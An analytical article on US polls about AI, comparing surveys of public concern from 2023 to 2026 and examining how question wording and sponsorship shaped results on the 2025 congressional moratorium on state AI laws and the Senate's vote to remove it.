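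The Pew and YouGov results most likely differ because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while YouGov asks them to predict its effects on society. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2024 could decide in 2025 that AI would harm society, which would change their answer to YouGov but not to Pew. Many people could have made this change, because in late 2024 about half of Americans were more concerned than excited but only about a third expected AI's effects on society to be negative. By June 2025 the two shares were almost equal. Pew also offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose in both Pew surveys, and some of them could have become more worried without changing their answer.

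Another possible explanation is that worry dipped in late 2024 and then recovered. Pew's last two surveys are ten months apart, so they would not show this. YouGov's December survey may have caught opinion near its lowest point, and the later rise would then partly be a return to normal. The extinction figures are consistent with a dip, at 46% in April 2023, 36% in December 2024 and 43% in June 2025. But there are too few surveys to tell whether worry really dipped or the December sample happened to be less worried than the public.

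The difference between Pew's probability panel and YouGov's opt-in panel probably matters less. It could easily make one pollster's figures higher than the other's, but it could explain a rise at YouGov and none at Pew only if the bias in YouGov's panel changed within seven months. That could happen if different kinds of people joined or responded, but YouGov used the same weighting targets in March and June, and its published results show no sign of such a change.

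In Pew's June survey, about six in ten people wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives, up from 55% in August 2024. This may also be a slight sign of growing worry, though people can want more control without being more worried, particularly when AI is appearing in more of the products they use.

### What people were worried about

In the same survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. Pew asked those who saw high risks to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Half of all respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to make them better. For creative thinking, 53% expected AI to make people worse and 16% expected it to make them better.

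Campaigners who cite the 57% as support for action against catastrophic AI are relying on an answer that, for many respondents, was about everyday concerns such as relationships. Those respondents may also want limits on the most powerful models, but Pew's question doesn't establish that.

The overall figures don't show differences by age, and which age group is more worried depends on the question. In August 2024, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of those under 30. But in June 2025, 61% of those under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over.

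Gallup's surveys with Bentley University went further than Pew's and found attitudes improving into 2025. Their comparison began in 2023, just after the jump in Pew's series. Starting when worry was unusually high made them more likely to find improvement than a comparison starting in December 2024, when YouGov's figures were low. The surveys also asked about AI's harms and benefits together, which is a different question from whether its effects on society will be negative.

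The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 41% in April 2025 to 47% in June, and was 46% in spring 2026. If the June result had been a fluke, the share should have fallen back towards 41%. Gallup and Quinnipiac University also found worry increasing by 2026. These later polls can't settle what happened between January and June 2025, but they make it less likely that YouGov's rise was only sampling error.

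## May and June: polls on the proposed ban on state AI laws

In April 2025, the month before the moratorium came before Congress, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 58% agreed, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The question did not distinguish between federal and state government, so people who agreed could have taken either side in the argument over state laws. In the same poll, 56% thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, far more than the 37% who told YouGov in March that they were concerned it could end the human race, though a threat to humanity's future can be something short of extinction.

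### What Congress proposed

The House version of the moratorium would have stopped states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to Poynter (2025), it exempted laws that make AI easier to buy, deploy or operate. Shortly before the vote, the House also exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

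Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium. States could still have passed new AI laws under it, but she thought they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce (Cantwell, 2025). Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists laws at risk, including Colorado's protections against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, and the right of people depicted in sexual deepfakes to sue. The moratorium contained no federal rules to replace them.

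On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a different version, under which states would have to accept the ten-year ban to receive money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money, though that would have been hard for a poor rural state. None of the polls described below mentioned broadband, so none measured opinion of the Senate's version.

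### Opposition in May and June

On 19–21 May, just before the House vote, YouGov asked 1,149 adult citizens whether they supported or opposed "Banning U.S. states from regulating artificial intelligence for the next 10 years" (*Policy Support*, 2025). Of these, 56% opposed the ban, 18% supported it and 27% were not sure. Even Republicans opposed it, by 55% to 21%. YouGov gave no arguments for or against, but the ban was one of 15 policies on a list that also included accepting a luxury jet from Qatar and a reality TV show in which immigrants compete for citizenship. More people opposed than supported 12 of the 15, so some respondents may have opposed the ban partly out of habit.

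The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 registered voters for Common Sense Media on 20–22 May. By then Common Sense Media was leading 77 organisations in a campaign against the moratorium. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* reports that 59% of voters opposed the moratorium and 25% supported it, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) paraphrases the question as whether the budget bill should "preempt states" from regulating AI for ten years.

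Echelon also asked voters about dangers to children, and 93% were concerned about children seeing highly sexualised AI-generated content. The release does not give the order of the questions, but if the ones about children came first, they could have raised opposition to the moratorium. Any effect was probably small, because YouGov found almost as much opposition in the same week without mentioning children.

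In Echelon's poll, 52% said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said it made them more likely to. People who already disliked the bill could have chosen the first answer as another way to object, so the 52% doesn't measure how many people the moratorium turned against it.

A larger share of voters in the Echelon poll, 81%, agreed with a statement that advances in AI are exciting but bring risks, and that with so much changing so quickly "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines" for ten years. Only 11% disagreed. The techbyslopes blog post *A Dangerous Disconnect* (2025) misreports this result as 81% of voters opposing the moratorium.

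Agreeing with that statement is much easier than opposing the moratorium. The statement opens with a remark about AI that hardly anyone would dispute, then describes the moratorium as its opponents would and gives no reason to support it. At least 22% of the sample must have agreed with the statement without opposing the moratorium. Some respondents must have both agreed with the statement and supported the moratorium, because 81% and 25% add up to more than 100%. The gap was wider among Republicans, of whom 78% agreed with the statement and 50% opposed the moratorium.

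The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a nonprofit whose scholars had criticised the moratorium, commissioned a poll from YouGov. On 18 June YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". IFS's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% in favour and 27% not sure. The question gave no arguments for or against the legislation. It described a flat ban, although IFS noted that the Senate's version gave states a "choice" that would cost them federal money.

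According to a reprint of the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) press release, Trump voters opposed the ban by 44% to 23%, with 33% not sure. IFS also stressed that voters aged 18–34 opposed the ban by more than seven to one, but so few of the 763 respondents were both that young and in favour of the ban that a handful of different answers would change the ratio a lot. In YouGov's May survey, adults under 30 opposed the ban by only about two to one.

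YouGov's May survey and the IFS poll had nearly identical overall results, though their samples differed and they were conducted a month apart. Neither measured whether respondents had heard of the moratorium. Many were probably forming an opinion as they read the question, so its exact wording matters more than it would for a familiar issue.

### The case for a single national policy

Supporters of the moratorium argued that conflicting state laws would burden companies. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, in Fortune (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be difficult to comply with 50 sets of regulations, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, warned that a patchwork would make America lose the AI race with China. Poynter reported that state legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025,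 but that 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted only about 75 new measures.

TechNet, a trade association that wants one national framework, polled voters with Morning Consult on 3–4 June, when the bill was before the Senate. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) shows that 76% of 2,065 registered voters preferred a single national policy. TechNet (2025) reported a similar figure, 75% of 1,978 registered voters, when it asked the same question on 22–24 November 2025, but that was nearly five months after the Senate had removed the moratorium, so the later poll can't measure opinion during the debate.

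Morning Consult asked respondents to choose between two options, "even if neither is exactly right":

- "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence"
- "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence"

In both its June and November surveys, TechNet asked respondents twice whether they supported a national policy on AI. Between the two askings, it reminded them of the 1,000 state bills, without mentioning how few had become law, and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Only one of the questions in between included an argument for state action, that federal regulation is too slow. Support for a national policy rose from 71% to 76% in June and from 71% to 75% in November, according to TechNet's full results. The arguments in between made little difference, but even the 71% came after questions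 about China winning the AI race and the benefits of a national standard.

The answer options probably mattered more, since neither question had a "not sure" option. Just before the first one in June, Morning Consult asked whether a single national standard was important for America to set standards for the rest of the world. This time people could say they had no opinion, and 22% did, while 63% agreed and 16% disagreed.

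A voter could prefer one national policy and still oppose the moratorium. TechNet's question offered a national policy in place of state laws, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their laws while no national policy existed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes this objection from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned of "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Many of TechNet's respondents may also have expected states to keep some role, because 70% agreed in June that national standards could still let states address their own residents' concerns.

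Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigned against preemption, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November, starting on the day TechNet's poll ended. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single federal standard with no state additions. Republicans preferred the single standard, by 46% to 38%. Earlier questions, which covered distrust of technology companies and the dispute between the parties over preemption, probably favoured the sponsor. Even so, the result shows that TechNet's question, by making national and state rules alternatives, left out a combination that many voters wanted.

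In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters about state regulation of AI and offered a compromise as one of the answers. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 50% chose the compromise, which would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not let them regulate AI and 14% were not sure. AIPI combined the first two groups and concluded that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. A supporter of national rules could just as fairly combine the 50% with the 16% and conclude that two-thirds would not let states regulate AI once Congress had acted. The question order may also have favoured state action, because respondents had already read about bioweapons, cyberattacks and losing control of AI (AIPI, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

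The 50% who chose AIPI's compromise could consistently have picked a national policy in TechNet's survey and opposed the moratorium in YouGov's.

### How much did the wording matter?

Congress returned to preemption in November 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) commissioned another YouGov poll, in which 57% opposed and 19% supported "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block state regulation (IFS, *Poll*). When YouGov asked a shorter question the following spring, opposition had a much smaller lead (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

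| Poll | Field dates | Sample | What respondents judged | Opposed | In favour | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 19–21 May 2025 | 1,149 adult citizens | Banning states from regulating AI for ten years | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| Echelon for Common Sense Media | 20–22 May 2025 | 1,022 registered voters | A ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% | 25% | about 16% |
| Institute for Family Studies/YouGov | 18 June 2025 | 763 voters from 2024 | Legislation to block states for ten years | 55% | 18% | 27% |
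| Institute for Family Studies/YouGov | November 2025 | US voters | A provision in a military spending bill, with no time limit | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | 40% | 31% | 30% |

YouGov's own surveys of May 2025 and spring 2026 are the easiest to compare, because both sampled adult citizens from the same panel. Opposition was 16 points lower in 2026 and support was 13 points higher, differences far too large to be due to chance. The 2026 question did not mention ten years, did not use the word "banning" and was not on a list of unpopular policies. Any of these changes could have reduced opposition.

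The missing time limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since IFS also dropped it in November and found opposition as high as before. But the IFS question mentioned a military spending bill, and some people may have objected to including AI policy in one. Opinion could also have changed in the ten months between YouGov's surveys. By November the White House was preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which may have persuaded some Republicans. To separate the effect of wording from a real change in opinion, a pollster would have to test each wording on a random half of the same sample, and none of these pollsters did.

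Falling support for regulation does not explain the change, because 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted more regulation of AI in spring 2026, up from 71% in March 2025. At least 35% therefore wanted more regulation but did not oppose blocking state laws. Polls that find support for strict rules, such as the Massachusetts one, don't show which government people want to write them.

### Did the polls influence the Senate?

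Opponents of the moratorium made sure senators could see the Echelon results. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* promoted the statement with which more than four in five voters had agreed, and Poynter cited the 59% in its fact-check of 20 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's list of objections to the moratorium quoted the argument about deepfakes from the article in which IFS reported its poll, but left out the polling figures.

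The Markup reports that Republican opponents gave other reasons, namely fears about the spread of deepfakes, threats to jobs and a loss of states' rights. A consumer advocate it interviewed credited pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known about the clause.

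Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the ban, wanted to protect children online and her state's musicians. Tennessee's ELVIS Act prohibits using AI to mimic a person's voice without permission. On 29 June, Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children and creators, according to News From The States. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the exemptions would probably fail because the new text also required that state laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. *US Senator Blackburn opposes latest proposal to pause state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by the night of 30 June she had abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell's attempt to remove the ban.

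The Echelon results had been public for a month when Blackburn agreed to the compromise, so they do not explain why she dropped it a day later. She had also campaigned on children's safety and artists' rights well before anyone polled on the moratorium. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn argued that states have every right to act until Congress passes laws that override theirs, a position close to the compromise that half of AIPI's respondents chose a year later.

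Opponents of the moratorium had also won over fewer senators than the 99–1 vote suggests. Senate Republicans led by Cruz had campaigned for it (TIME, 2025), yet at most one senator voted to keep it, so most of its supporters must have voted to remove it. They presumably did so because a few Republican defections and united Democratic opposition had already ensured its defeat. The polls may have made it easier for those few Republicans to defect, but there is no direct evidence that a poll changed any senator's vote.
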